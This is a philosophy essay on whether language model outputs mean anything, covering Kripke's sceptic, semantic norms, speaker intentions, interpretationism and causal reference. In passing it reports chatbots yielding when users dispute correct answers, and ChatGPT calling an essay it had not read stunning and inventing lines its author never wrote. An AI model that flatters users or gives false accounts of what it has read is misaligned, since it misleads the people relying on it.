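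On her account of meaning, a speaker must be disposed to use a word in a certain way and to regard those uses as appropriate. The first disposition determines what the word means, and the second distinguishes a speaker who understands it from a parrot or an automaton. A speaker who uses the word in a way that fits neither disposition has made a mistake.

Alexander Miller objects that Ginsborg's first condition is still a disposition, so Kripke's point about finite speakers still applies. He also doubts that anyone could regard a use as appropriate without already taking the word to have a meaning or a standard of correctness. Olivia Sultanescu objects that whether a use is correct should not depend on how it seems to the speaker. The person who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5 presumably finds that answer appropriate too, so Ginsborg's second condition doesn't help make it a mistake.

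A chatbot can print "68 + 57 = 115" and, when asked to check, print that the answer is wrong. If regarding a use as appropriate were only a disposition to produce words of approval, a model could meet both of Ginsborg's conditions. She wants more than this, since she intends the attitude to separate speakers from automata. But then we can't use her theory to decide whether a model means anything until we know whether it has the attitude, and its printed approval doesn't settle that.

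### Rules that would have to come first

Even if the argument about "green" succeeded, it would show only that norms follow from meaning, so a causal account could still explain where the meaning comes from. Kripke also reasons from what the woman means to what she ought to say.

If norms create meaning, some rules must apply to a word before it has its meaning. Glüer and Wikforss compare such rules to the ban on spearing an opponent with one's stick, which helps make a game ice hockey.

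Such a rule could be in force for a speaker in several ways. She might follow it each time she uses the word. She might accept it without always following it, like a hockey player who spears someone on purpose and gets a penalty. Or it might bind her whether or not she accepts it, as a country's laws bind citizens who reject them. The first possibility threatens a regress, because one apparently must understand a rule to follow it. If understanding always consists in following a further rule, nobody could start following rules. Robert Brandom tries to avoid this regress by locating the basic norms in what people do.

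### Causes, functions and false sentences

If correctness implies no ought, Kripke's third objection gives no advance reason to reject causal and functional accounts of what outputs mean. Such an account has to explain why "is the capital of Spain" is true of Madrid and not of Barcelona, but it doesn't have to show that anyone ought to apply the phrase to Madrid.

Even if correctness is normative, the objection may be weaker than Kripke thought. Papineau (1999) agrees that there are true statements about how people ought to judge, but argues that they raise no special problem for someone who thinks everything is part of nature. Boghossian points out that a dispositional theory must in any case distinguish a speaker's answers under ideal conditions from her actual ones to allow for mistakes. Whatever is normative about meaning could lie in that difference.

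These accounts still face the indeterminacy arguments. Suppose someone proposes that "+" in a model's output stands for whatever function the model would follow under ideal conditions. This principle assigns meanings on the basis of dispositions, but the sceptic can offer another that assigns quaddition to "+" on the basis of the same dispositions. The dispositions don't determine which principle is right. A causal theorist faces the same difficulty with the principle that links a word's history to its referent.

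If correctness implies an ought, then when a model prints "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", someone presumably ought not to have produced that sentence. The model is the obvious candidate. It could have printed "Madrid" instead, in the sense that "Madrid" had some probability of coming next. But a roulette wheel that stops on red could also have stopped on black, and it had no duty to. A model is far more complicated than a roulette wheel, and it changes its output when people give it reasons. A normativist would have to say whether these differences are enough for it to have duties.

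Suppose a language model outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". The company that made the model may have a duty not to mislead its customers, but that duty comes from morals or law rather than from the meaning of "capital". None of its engineers said anything about Barcelona. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that outputs are true or false because of what the designers intended, which could explain why the sentence is false without making it the designers' assertion. A pupil who copies the sentence into her homework does apply "capital of Spain" to Barcelona, but the sentence was false before she copied it.

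The normativist's best option is to separate the rules that give a sentence its meaning from the duties of whatever produced it. A dog that runs across a road at a red light breaks no law, but the light still means stop because of rules that bind drivers. The sentence about Barcelona could likewise have its conventional meaning because of norms that bind speakers of English, even if those norms don't bind the model.

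Benjamin Jarvis suggests another kind of ought. A map ought to show the land correctly because that is what a map is for, and this is a claim about the map rather than an instruction to anyone. In the same sense, a model's output might be something that ought to be true. But this ought comes from a purpose, so a functional account that could explain the purpose might also explain the ought.

### Which norm is in force

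Appealing to norms to make meaning determinate raises a version of the problem it was meant to solve. Suppose a speaker ought to use "plus" as her community requires. The sceptic can say that the community requires her to give the quum rather than the sum. Everything that anyone has so far corrected or let pass fits both requirements equally well. Wright (2012) notes that the contents of rules are open to the same doubt as all other contents.

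Suppose the people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning reject every wrong sum they see. Their verdicts fit the norm that the model ought to give the sum, and also the norm that it ought to give the sum for numbers of up to a million digits and 5 for anything longer. The company's guidelines may require accurate arithmetic, but the sceptic can reinterpret the word "arithmetic" too.

A normativist can reply that a norm is distinct from the sentence that states it. If speakers ought to answer with the sum, they ought to do so however anyone interprets that sentence. Lewis made the same move for causes when he said that a causal connection doesn't depend on the interpretation of "cause". But the normativist still has to explain why this norm is in force rather than one of its rivals. If she says that it just is, her opponent can say with equal justification that people just mean addition.

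### Hattiangadi's two denials

Hattiangadi denies that there are semantic norms and, with Schoubye, denies that models' outputs mean anything. Their reason for the second claim is that models lack the right intentions. An intention is a fact about whoever produces a sentence, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't say that anyone ought to have these intentions. The two claims would conflict if the reason were instead that models aren't subject to norms.

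Hattiangadi and Schoubye's language sounds normative in places. They speak of what the conventions of a language permit, and call some uses of words linguistically inappropriate. But what a convention permits need not be what anyone ought to do or has reason to do. On David Lewis's account, a convention is a regularity that people maintain because it serves a common purpose and others have followed it before. Arguably, such a regularity can exist without anyone prescribing anything. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye understand conventions this way, the two denials are consistent.

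Whether meaning is normative is largely independent of whether models' outputs have meaning. Hattiangadi answers no to both questions. A normativist can answer yes to both if she thinks the norms of English give the printed sentence its meaning whether or not they bind the model. Anyone who argues that the outputs lack meaning because norms are absent has to show that the norms must bind whatever produces the sentence.

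Hattiangadi's position also relies heavily on intentions. She and Schoubye say that a speaker's beliefs about what words mean can be implicit, consisting of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. An implicit intention is a connection between these internal representations and what the speaker then says. This description contains no oughts, and they argue that a model's vectors don't satisfy it. But a correspondence with Madrid can be permuted into a correspondence with Paris, in a brain as much as in a model, so they also need to explain to the sceptic what makes one correspondence the right one.

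## Intentions and interpreters as what fixes meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. They conclude that language models' outputs mean nothing, because the models lack these intentions. Some opponents reply that words keep their usual meanings whatever the speaker intends. Others reply that a model does have intentions if ascribing them is the best way to make sense of what it does.

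### Bats, glasses and a tall child

Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners think she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If that is right, her intention determines what "bat" means even when no sensible listener would guess it.

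Suppose instead that Sita can't tell which kind of bat it is. She knows that the sentence is true on one reading, but it would still be strange for her to say it. This suggests that a speaker must have one kind in mind. Someone who merely reports what she overheard is an exception, since she can leave the choice to the original speaker.

In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" could be either woman. The example answers the objection that a model's pronouns always refer back to somebody already mentioned, because a model can't point at people. Both women have been mentioned, and a little background changes which reading is natural. If Sita needs her red glasses to see anything far away, "she" is probably Sita.

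A speaker says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old boy who measures 130 cm. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the average height at that age as 102 to 109 cm, a figure they credit to ChatGPT. Malik is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being, and the speaker's intention determines which comparison she is making. If a model produced the sentence, there would be no fact about which comparison applied, unless the output was "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt.

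That last exception covers many cases, because people mostly use chatbots by asking them things. Someone who asks whether Malik is tall for his age, for example, has already supplied the comparison.

### From a few words to all of them

In these cases, intentions determine which of the readings that English allows is meant. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has little ambiguity, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a more general argument. They say that conventions give a string its meaning in a particular language, but that infinitely many languages are possible, and conventions are arbitrary and change over time, as those for "awful" did. People can use a language to communicate only if speaker and hearer converge on one interpretation. So the speaker has to pick out a particular set of conventions, by intending to express something and having some belief about how others will interpret her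 words.

This doesn't let speakers mean whatever they like. Sita can't say "There is something in the boot" to Canadians in Toronto and mean the trunk of a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her that way.

The argument that meaning requires intentions is weakest where it moves from how a language works in general to each use of it. A currency exists only because people accept it, but a coin is still money when a vending machine hands it out as change. One could answer that somebody else minted the machine's coins, whereas a model composes new sentences. But conventions mostly cover words and ways of combining them, and the model takes both from English. Anyone who gives this answer must therefore explain why a new combination of existing words needs an intention behind it to have meaning.

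### Intentions without a mental ceremony

Few speakers ever think about linguistic conventions, and small children can't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit intentions, which show in behaviour even if the speaker can't put them into words. Sita has two concepts, one for each kind of bat. If the mammal concept is part of the belief that leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about a mammal.

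They give several reasons for thinking that models have nothing like this. The tokeniser cuts text into tokens based on common sequences of characters rather than meaningful units. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict a token. They also compare how Sita and a model would answer someone who asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that the university is near there, and she wants to give a sincere answer. A model calculates probabilities and draws a token partly at random, and the tokens it could draw may lead to answers with different meanings.

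The point about the tokeniser is weak. Speech doesn't reach the ear divided into meaningful units either, and common English words usually survive the tokeniser whole. The point about training isn't much stronger, because a student whose teachers reward only exam marks may still learn some chemistry. The comparison with Sita is more troubling, but it describes her in terms of memories and beliefs and the model in terms of arithmetic. One could describe Sita just as unflatteringly in terms of her neurons. The contrast counts against the model only if the model can't also be truthfully described in terms of what it remembers.

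### Whether "bat" has a single vector

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether the word refers to a mammal or to sports equipment. They infer that this vector can't determine which kind of bat an output is about, even if it causes the output.

The claim is true of the vector that enters the first layer but false of the vectors in later layers, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe as context-sensitive. "Bat" gets a different vector there after "The cave was dark, and a" than after "She walked out to the wicket with her".

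A model prints "bat" because of the vector at the position before the word, not the vector for "bat" itself, which the model computes only once the word is in the text. If the text so far is "Are there any mammals that can fly? Yes, a", the vector for the last "a" contains information from the question about mammals, which makes "bat" a probable next word. So the state that causes the output can differ between the two kinds of bat, as the account of implicit intentions requires.

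Having two different vectors doesn't show that the model has Sita's two concepts, because the vectors can differ without either being about mammals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations. But this is the reinterpretation argument again, which applies equally to Sita's concepts.

The preceding text doesn't always settle the meaning, either. If a model prints "A bat is stuck in the window" with nothing before it to suggest animals or sport, its state may favour neither meaning, and then perhaps nothing determines which kind of bat the output is about. A philosopher who prints the same sentence as an example of ambiguity also has no particular kind in mind, but her sentence still has two meanings in English and isn't a meaningless string.

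### Meaning by pretence

If language models' outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem meaningful. Someone who finds an ant trail that looks like a sentence about a bat can read it by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning this produces ersatz meaning, and they think that people reading a chatbot's output supply it automatically.

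The pretence can be sensible. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." On this view, there is no fact about what "bat" means here, so she wouldn't strictly be misunderstanding if she took it to mean a club. She should still take it to mean the animal, because that reading is relevant to her question and she may learn something from it, while the other makes the sentence obviously false.

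This seems inconsistent with the exception for "tall". If an output can take its comparison from the prompt, it is hard to see why this output can't take the animal sense of "bat" from a question about mammals.

It is also unclear why the pretence is useful. Sita learns nothing about windows by reading the ants' trail as English, but people who read a chatbot's directions as English often get to the right station. One explanation is that a model's statistics reflect what well-informed people wrote, so its outputs are evidence of the facts, just as tree rings are evidence of past rainfall without meaning anything in a language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that outputs would then not be testimony, and leave open how readers get knowledge from them.

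But people can learn from tree rings without reading them as English, whereas a traveller who took "West 4th Street" in the directions to be the name of an airport would get lost. So some ersatz meanings are plainly better than others. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think the most useful interpretation of an output gives its actual meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that they don't see what supports this stronger claim.

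### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that chatbots' outputs are meaningful without attributing minds to chatbots. They imagine the chatbot Claude answering a question with "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and ask whether this is an English sentence with its usual meaning, leaving aside whether Claude means anything by it. In their view, three claims can't all be true: that chatbots' outputs are meaningful, that outputs are meaningful only if the chatbot intends to communicate, and that chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim, while Stone and Stojnić reject the second.

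People who doubt that chatbots have intentions have better reasons than the tokeniser. Fine-tuning scores texts by how much raters would like them, and nothing ensures that the scores favour any particular message. For example, a model might learn to begin with "Yes" whichever of two answers is right. Another reason is that forming an intention commits a person to a course of action, and it isn't clear that choosing a high-scoring text commits a chatbot to anything.

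Stone and Stojnić don't find the missing intentions in the designers either, though *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* does. Programmers who write software to turn weather data into forecasts decide what its sentences should convey. But when the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about her essays and it called "that" a stunning piece, no designer had decided that the word should refer to her essay. ChatGPT hadn't read the piece, and it later attributed lines to her that she hadn't written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call such outputs false only if they mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the outputs are false on their ersatz meaning, which is clumsy but consistent.

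The argument about slips of the tongue threatens them more. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point because what she said is false, even though she didn't intend to use the word "rats." Stone and Stojnić explain the slip by how people produce speech. An idea activates several related entries in a speaker's mental dictionary, and the most active entry is selected, even if it is the wrong one. They hold that this selection determines which word she has used, and that the word keeps its usual meaning.

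One could reply that the contestant did intend to speak English. Slips show that a speaker can use a word without intending to, but not that she could have no intentions at all. But Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves although it has no intention of following the rules. The comparison seems fair, since someone who loses to the program can't claim that it never made a move.

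Sita's mistake about the baseball bat fits both accounts. She intended to talk about a mammal, and she selected the word for the mammal. The case therefore gives no reason to prefer intentions to selection.

Whether a model selects words in the relevant sense is partly an empirical question. "Racket" can mean a noise or a piece of sports equipment, and linguists count these as two words with separate histories. According to Stone and Stojnić, training pushes the vectors for some occurrences of "racket" towards values that help predict "tennis" and "serve", and the vectors for others towards values that help predict "din" and "banging". The studies they cite examined BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words, so the findings are indirect evidence about the models behind current chatbots. The selected item must also trace back through the training text to the coining of the right word.

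### Pronouns without intentions

In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz is reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence lists two things that happened to Stanley. Most philosophers would say the speaker's intention decides which. Stone and Stojnić say rules of English tie the pronoun to the way the two clauses connect. Their evidence includes "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." In one study, people judged this sentence defective, as if the speaker had used "her" for Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense as the referent. Stone and Stojnić think this impression persists even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher.

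Some readers may hear the sentence as about Thatcher more easily than this suggests. Even if the rules exist, the tickling sentence allows two connections between its clauses, and something has to determine which one a speaker has produced. The same is true of the example with Sita, Maya and the glasses. In a person, a further selection made while producing speech might determine this. Stone and Stojnić offer less evidence that a model makes such a selection than that it separates the senses of a word. Some outputs may therefore be indeterminate between a few readings.

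On their account, outputs have only as much determinacy as English has. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also avoids relying on intentions. It draws on theories that explain a word's meaning by a community's naming practice or by the word's history of reproduction. If Quine or Kripke's sceptic is right about the people in that community, their words have no determinate meaning to pass on to a model's outputs.

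### Interpreting Karl

Interpretationism is meant to explain what fixes the content of people's thoughts and words, and it could apply to models too. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) recounts David Lewis's version of the problem, in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means by his words. Donald Davidson, who posed the problem first, allowed the interpreter only facts about behaviour. Interpretationists hold that Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings are whatever the best solution assigns to him.

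*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

For Davidson and Dennett, whether a model has beliefs and intentions depends little on the details of its tokeniser and vectors. On their view, if the best explanation of a chatbot's directions is that it believes the F train goes to West 4th Street and intends to tell the user so, then it has that belief and intention, and its output can satisfy Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own condition for having a meaning. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye claim that models lack intentions, they therefore assume that this kind of interpretationism is false.

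Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), note that interpretationism gives the sensible result that people have beliefs and desires and apples don't. They think some of what models do, mainly their use of new names, is easier to explain by beliefs and intentions than by the details of how they work internally. They conclude only that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true and accepts this explanation should become more confident that models have such states.

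### What charity requires

Behaviour alone doesn't determine which interpretation is right. A man who puts on a coat may want to be warm and believe coats keep people warm, or may want to be cold and believe coats cool people down. Interpretationists use a principle of charity, by which the interpreter prefers beliefs and desires that make the man's actions reasonable in his circumstances. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* suggests that this reliance on rationality defines the approach.

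Whether charity is a normative requirement depends on how much it demands. It might demand only that a person's beliefs are consistent and that his actions serve his desires. That could be stated as a mathematical pattern, without an "ought", and checked against a system. But a man who thinks that coats cool people down also fits the pattern. To rule him out, the interpreter has to assume that people believe roughly what their evidence supports, and it is hard to explain what evidence supports without saying what someone ought to believe.

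The stronger demand also helps against the quus argument, even though the woman's dispositions fit both addition and the sceptic's rival function. If she had learned from ordinary sums and concluded that the answer is always 5 when the numbers being added are large enough, she would have formed a bizarre belief for no reason. Charity therefore favours interpreting her as meaning addition, and the same goes for a model if a model can have reasonable beliefs.

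Normative facts would then help determine meaning. But these facts would be about which beliefs are reasonable, not how the woman ought to use "plus", so someone who denies that there are semantic norms could accept them. A philosopher who wants to explain meaning only in terms of causes, training and function would have to explain reasonableness in those terms too.

### Ties

Charity may leave several interpretations equally good. When a chatbot prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", it may believe that Madrid is the capital and want to inform the user, or it may have no beliefs about Spain and only want to print strings that raters would like. Its behaviour is reasonable on either interpretation. The second fits better when a user disputes a correct answer and the chatbot gives in, which Stone and Stojnić report that chatbots often do. The first fits better if the chatbot keeps using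 the right answer in later calculations even when raters wouldn't notice.

If the two interpretations were equally good over everything the chatbot would do, an interpretationist couldn't say that only one of them was correct, because on that view the correct interpretation is just the best one. There would be no fact about whether the chatbot's word "Madrid" is about a city. Davidson thought that some ties are as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but this one isn't. Chalmers says more generally that theories of content based on how a system uses its states often leave many indeterminacies.

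Lewis's preference for natural properties won't often decide between interpretations that fit equally well. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* points out that we call the stuff in the sea "water" but refuse to call tea "water", although seawater contains far more of other chemicals than tea does. Human interests seem to explain the difference. Dennett arguably gives the interpreter's interests such a role, but Robert Williams, a recent defender of interpretationism, objects to building them into a theory of what beliefs are. He argues that a person's beliefs would then depend on their interpreter's projects and beliefs, which would in turn depend on someone else's.

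The subject's own interests look more relevant. When interpreting a lion, we should consider what matters to lions. This is awkward for a chatbot, because whether it has interests, and which ones, is part of what we are trying to learn by interpreting it.

Lewis's version of the task offers another solution, since it lets the interpreter examine the system's internal states. Chalmers proposes interpreting a language model from its weights, activations, history and the relevant facts about its surroundings. If researchers found that the state behind "Madrid" tracked raters' approval and had no connection with anything else about the city, that would favour the interpretation about raters, even if the model's behaviour fitted both interpretations.

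### Whether models have beliefs and intentions

Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, wants and supposes. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a plan not to. He also uses a broader notion of belief and desire that doesn't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can have the goal of reaching 70 degrees. This avoids a long dispute over whether the system has a mind, but a thermostat's goal isn't an intention to tell anyone anything, which is what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for.

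An experiment he describes shows how hard it would be to write the log. Researchers found the activations in GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then altered the model so that it printed "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could presumably complete both sentences. There may be no fact about whether the altered model believes that the tower is in Rome, although a larger model might behave more consistently.

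Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, conclude that models represent the world but that the evidence about beliefs, desires and intentions is inconclusive. They say an interpretationist must ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by its pursuing goals, and they find its behaviour in games suggestive of this. One of their worries is that a model that only prints text has few ways of acting, but this applies less to a model that can run programs or use a web browser.

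*AI Wellbeing* considers language agents, programs that keep a record of sentences and use a language model to decide what to do next. One agent's makers gave it a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The paper suggests that the sentences in such an agent's record are the best candidates for its beliefs and desires. We can then easily find out what the agent wants by reading those sentences, but only because we already know what they mean. So the agent's desires can't explain what the sentences mean.

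Better evidence that a model has goals wouldn't settle whether it means anything by its words. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine someone who has ordinary beliefs and desires but knows no French, and who reads French sentences aloud phonetically. She has intentions, but it is still an open question whether the sentences are meaningful when she says them. Similarly, a model that clearly intended to win a game might have no intention to say that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

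### Content from experience

Some philosophers think that content comes from conscious experience. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* calls this the phenomenal intentionality programme. On this view, when you see a red square, what the experience is like for you determines how the world would have to be for the experience to be accurate. Supporters extend the idea to thought. They hold that there is something it is like to think that Madrid is a capital, and that this gives the thought part of its content, while causal connections to the world determine the rest.

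A person's experience could break ties between interpretations without any appeal to charity. If two interpretations make equally good sense of what a woman does, the right one is whichever matches her experience. But Kripke's sceptic has already rejected feelings as an answer to what fixes meaning. Other philosophers, such as Michael Tye, reverse the explanation and say that an experience feels as it does because of what it represents. If they are right, something other than the feeling has to fix the content.

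Most beliefs aren't conscious most of the time. People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. A supporter of the view that content depends on conscious experience can say that a dormant belief gets its content from the conscious thoughts it would produce. If a model has no experience, its stored information can't produce conscious thoughts, so on this view its states would have no content of their own and it would mean nothing by its outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein concentrate on other theories of representation, partly because it is hard to say whether an AI system could have the experiences this one requires.

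Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't rely on the view, but one of their notes comes close to it. They say that implicit intentions, unlike digestion, are not wholly inaccessible to consciousness. If a model isn't conscious, everything inside it is as inaccessible as digestion, so none of it could be an implicit intention, however its vectors vary with context. This argument would be simpler than the one about "bat", but it needs the premise that models aren't conscious, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't defend. It also wouldn't show that the printed sentence is meaningless. English speakers have conscious thoughts about Madrid, and if words spoken by a slip of the tongue keep their usual meanings, the words in a model's sentences might too.

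## Causal accounts: reference inherited from the training text

If words keep their usual meanings even when someone says them by mistake, something besides the speaker's thoughts at that moment must help connect words to things. According to the causal theory of reference, the history of a word's use makes this connection. For example, "Madrid" refers to the city because a chain of speakers and writers links the name to it. Language models learn from what those people wrote, so a model's words might refer for the same reason.

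### How names reach new speakers

An older theory, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, holds that a speaker associates a name with certain information, and that the name refers to whoever fits it. Kripke rejected this theory in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) because people can use a name successfully when they know almost nothing about its bearer. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* gives the example of Martha, who has lived for years with an isolated community in the South Pacific. She first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that he was not born in the United States. If she then asks whether Obama is still alive, she is asking about Obama, although the only thing she has heard about him is false.

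Kripke explained such cases with an initial naming and a chain of speakers. A baby's parents name him Richard Feynman and talk about him to their friends, who talk to other people. Years later a man hears the name in a marketplace. He knows that Feynman is a famous physicist, but he can't tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann and has forgotten who mentioned the name. He can still refer to Feynman, because the name reached him through a chain that goes back to Feynman.

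Mandelkern and Linzen extend their example of Luke to make the same point. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved this, so Luke's information about Peano fits Gödel instead. On the older theory, Luke's text message would be a true statement about Gödel, not a false one about Peano. The causal theory avoids this result because the name reached Luke through people who used it for Peano.

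### A model that reads Luke's article

If a language model trains on the same article and prints "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", a critic may object that the model has only received strings of characters, and that the shape of a string doesn't connect it to a mathematician. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings have histories. Somebody wrote "Peano" in the article because of a chain of uses that began with Peano, and the model prints "Peano" because of the article. Luke doesn't know this history either, and mistakenly thinks it leads to the discoverer of the proof, but it still fixes what his word refers to.

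Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. The causal chain that gives a word its reference runs through a community of speakers, and someone could deny that a model belongs to one. Mandelkern and Linzen take chatbots' fairly ordinary conversation as evidence that models do belong. This evidence is weak, because a program that only imitated speakers would converse in the same way. One might also require members of a community to draw some of the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Models should be able to meet this requirement, because they learn mainly how words relate to other words.

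Another of their examples is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and transmits his replies. If he learned to converse, most people would presumably accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The case is good evidence that speakers don't need to see or touch anything to refer. But Izzy has a human mind, so his case doesn't show that anything can refer without intending to.

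### Whether training can replace an intention

Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it as a name for his pet aardvark, he doesn't meet this condition. The philosopher Fintan Mallory objects that a chatbot never repeats a name intentionally, so whatever chain connects its output to the training text doesn't depend on such intentions.

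Mandelkern and Linzen think that referring to something requires only a slight intention. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but that intention doesn't determine what "Peano" refers to. At most he needs an implicit intention to use the name as his community does, which a small child can have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention.

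Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. In his view, a speaker must intend to keep a name's reference only when she first learns the name. Afterwards she uses it more or less automatically, and it keeps its reference as long as she doesn't intend to change it. A model without mental states can't intend to change the reference, so the only problem is that it also learns the name without the initial intention. That intention makes later uses continue earlier ones, and Koch argues that training does the same, because engineers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training text does.

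Training does produce a good deal of continuity, but Koch also says that engineers have built models so that they can't knowingly depart from established use the way the aardvark's owner does. A model without intentions can still depart from it unknowingly. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to suggest a name for her aardvark, and it prints "Call him Napoleon. Napoleon will be happiest if he can dig." In the second sentence the name refers to the aardvark, although in the training text it referred to the emperor and the woman hasn't yet used it for anything. Koch could reply that the model is still imitating people, who do name pets after emperors. But then imitating people includes starting new chains, and the model's design doesn't determine whether it has started a new chain or continued an old one on a given occasion, whereas a person's intention does.

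### Which Muhammad

"Peano" has one well-known bearer, but millions of men are named Muhammad, and the training text mentions many of them. A theory Gareth Evans proposed in the 1970s might help to choose between them. On Kripke's theory, a name keeps its reference unless someone intends to change it. Evans pointed out that reference can also change by accident. His example was "Madagascar", which he said named part of the African mainland until Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island.

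Evans therefore looked at the information that speakers now associate with a name, by which he meant their beliefs. In his view, the name refers to the dominant causal source of that information, roughly the thing that most of it comes from, whether or not it is accurate. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that philosophers should remove from such theories whatever is peculiar to human beings, leaving conditions that other systems could meet. Koch does this with Evans's theory. He suggests that the information a model associates with a name is roughly its data about which words occur around that name. The name then refers to the dominant source of the information that the human authors associated with it.

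This principle sometimes gives a different referent from Kripke's chain. Luke's information about Peano comes from what Gödel did, because somebody made a mistake. If that makes Gödel the dominant source, Luke's "Peano" refers to Gödel, and so does "Peano" in the output of a model that learned the name only from that article. Anyone who is sure that Luke has said something false about Peano has a reason to prefer Kripke's version.

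The name "Muhammad" raises a different difficulty. The dominant source of the information surrounding the name in the training text is probably the prophet of Islam. But when a chatbot summarises an email from a plumber called Muhammad, the name refers to the plumber. So someone has to sort the information by person before looking for its source. Kripke's version is also incomplete. A boy who learns the name from his mother can intend to use it as she did, but a model learned it from countless writers who used it for different people, so it has no single predecessor to follow.

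Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar problem with "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where "kiwi" could refer to a fruit or a bird. One can check whether the word's vector lies among those for the fruit or those for the bird, as researchers did with other ambiguous words in BERT. One can also check whether the model gives words for other birds a higher probability at that point in the sentence, as it should if "kiwi" refers to the bird. Without access to the vectors or probabilities, one can read the surrounding text. These methods help find out what "kiwi" refers to, but a theory of reference should also explain what makes it refer to that. The explanation matters mostly when the methods disagree, as they can.

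Suppose the email says that Muhammad the plumber grew up in Leeds, and the chatbot's summary says that Muhammad was born in Mecca. In one of the model's later layers, where context affects the vector for "Muhammad", that vector might lie among those for the prophet. This would explain why "Mecca" was a probable word, but the surrounding text is about the plumber. The summary's statement is either a false one about the plumber or a true one about the prophet.

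The surrounding text seems more important than the vector in determining what the printed sentence means. English readers use that text to interpret names, and nobody who complained about the summary would accept the excuse that it was true of someone else. The vector is better evidence of what the model represents, and might show that the model has mixed up two people, as a human assistant might.

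Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers a model whose training text uses "Aristotle" both for the philosopher and for the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis. In a sentence about the doctrine of the four causes, the name refers to the philosopher, and in one that mentions Jackie Onassis, it probably refers to the magnate. When the context gives fewer clues, Green says, there may be no fact about which man the name refers to. He doesn't think this counts against models in particular, because people's words are also sometimes ambiguous in ways they haven't noticed.

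### Water and oxygen

Kripke extended his theory from names to words for natural kinds. People might introduce "gold" for the substance that makes up almost all of the samples in front of them, then pass the word on as they do a name. Following Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, Koch also includes words for social kinds, such as "money" and "woman", provided that speakers introduced them for whatever is of the same type as certain examples.

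Mandelkern and Linzen support the theory with Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet that seems exactly like ours but has the compound XYZ in its rivers instead of H₂O. Even before anyone knew chemistry, "water" referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there. Speakers on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", so the difference in reference must come from which liquid is in the word's history on each planet.

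Ostertag replies in *Language Models and Externalism* that any history that includes H₂O also includes oxygen. He relies on the idea that an explanation always explains why one thing is so rather than another. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. If John has paresis and José and Maryan never had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he developed paresis and they didn't, but not why he developed it and another untreated patient didn't. Likewise, history can explain why our word "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, which has never been here, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, which was present whenever H₂O was.

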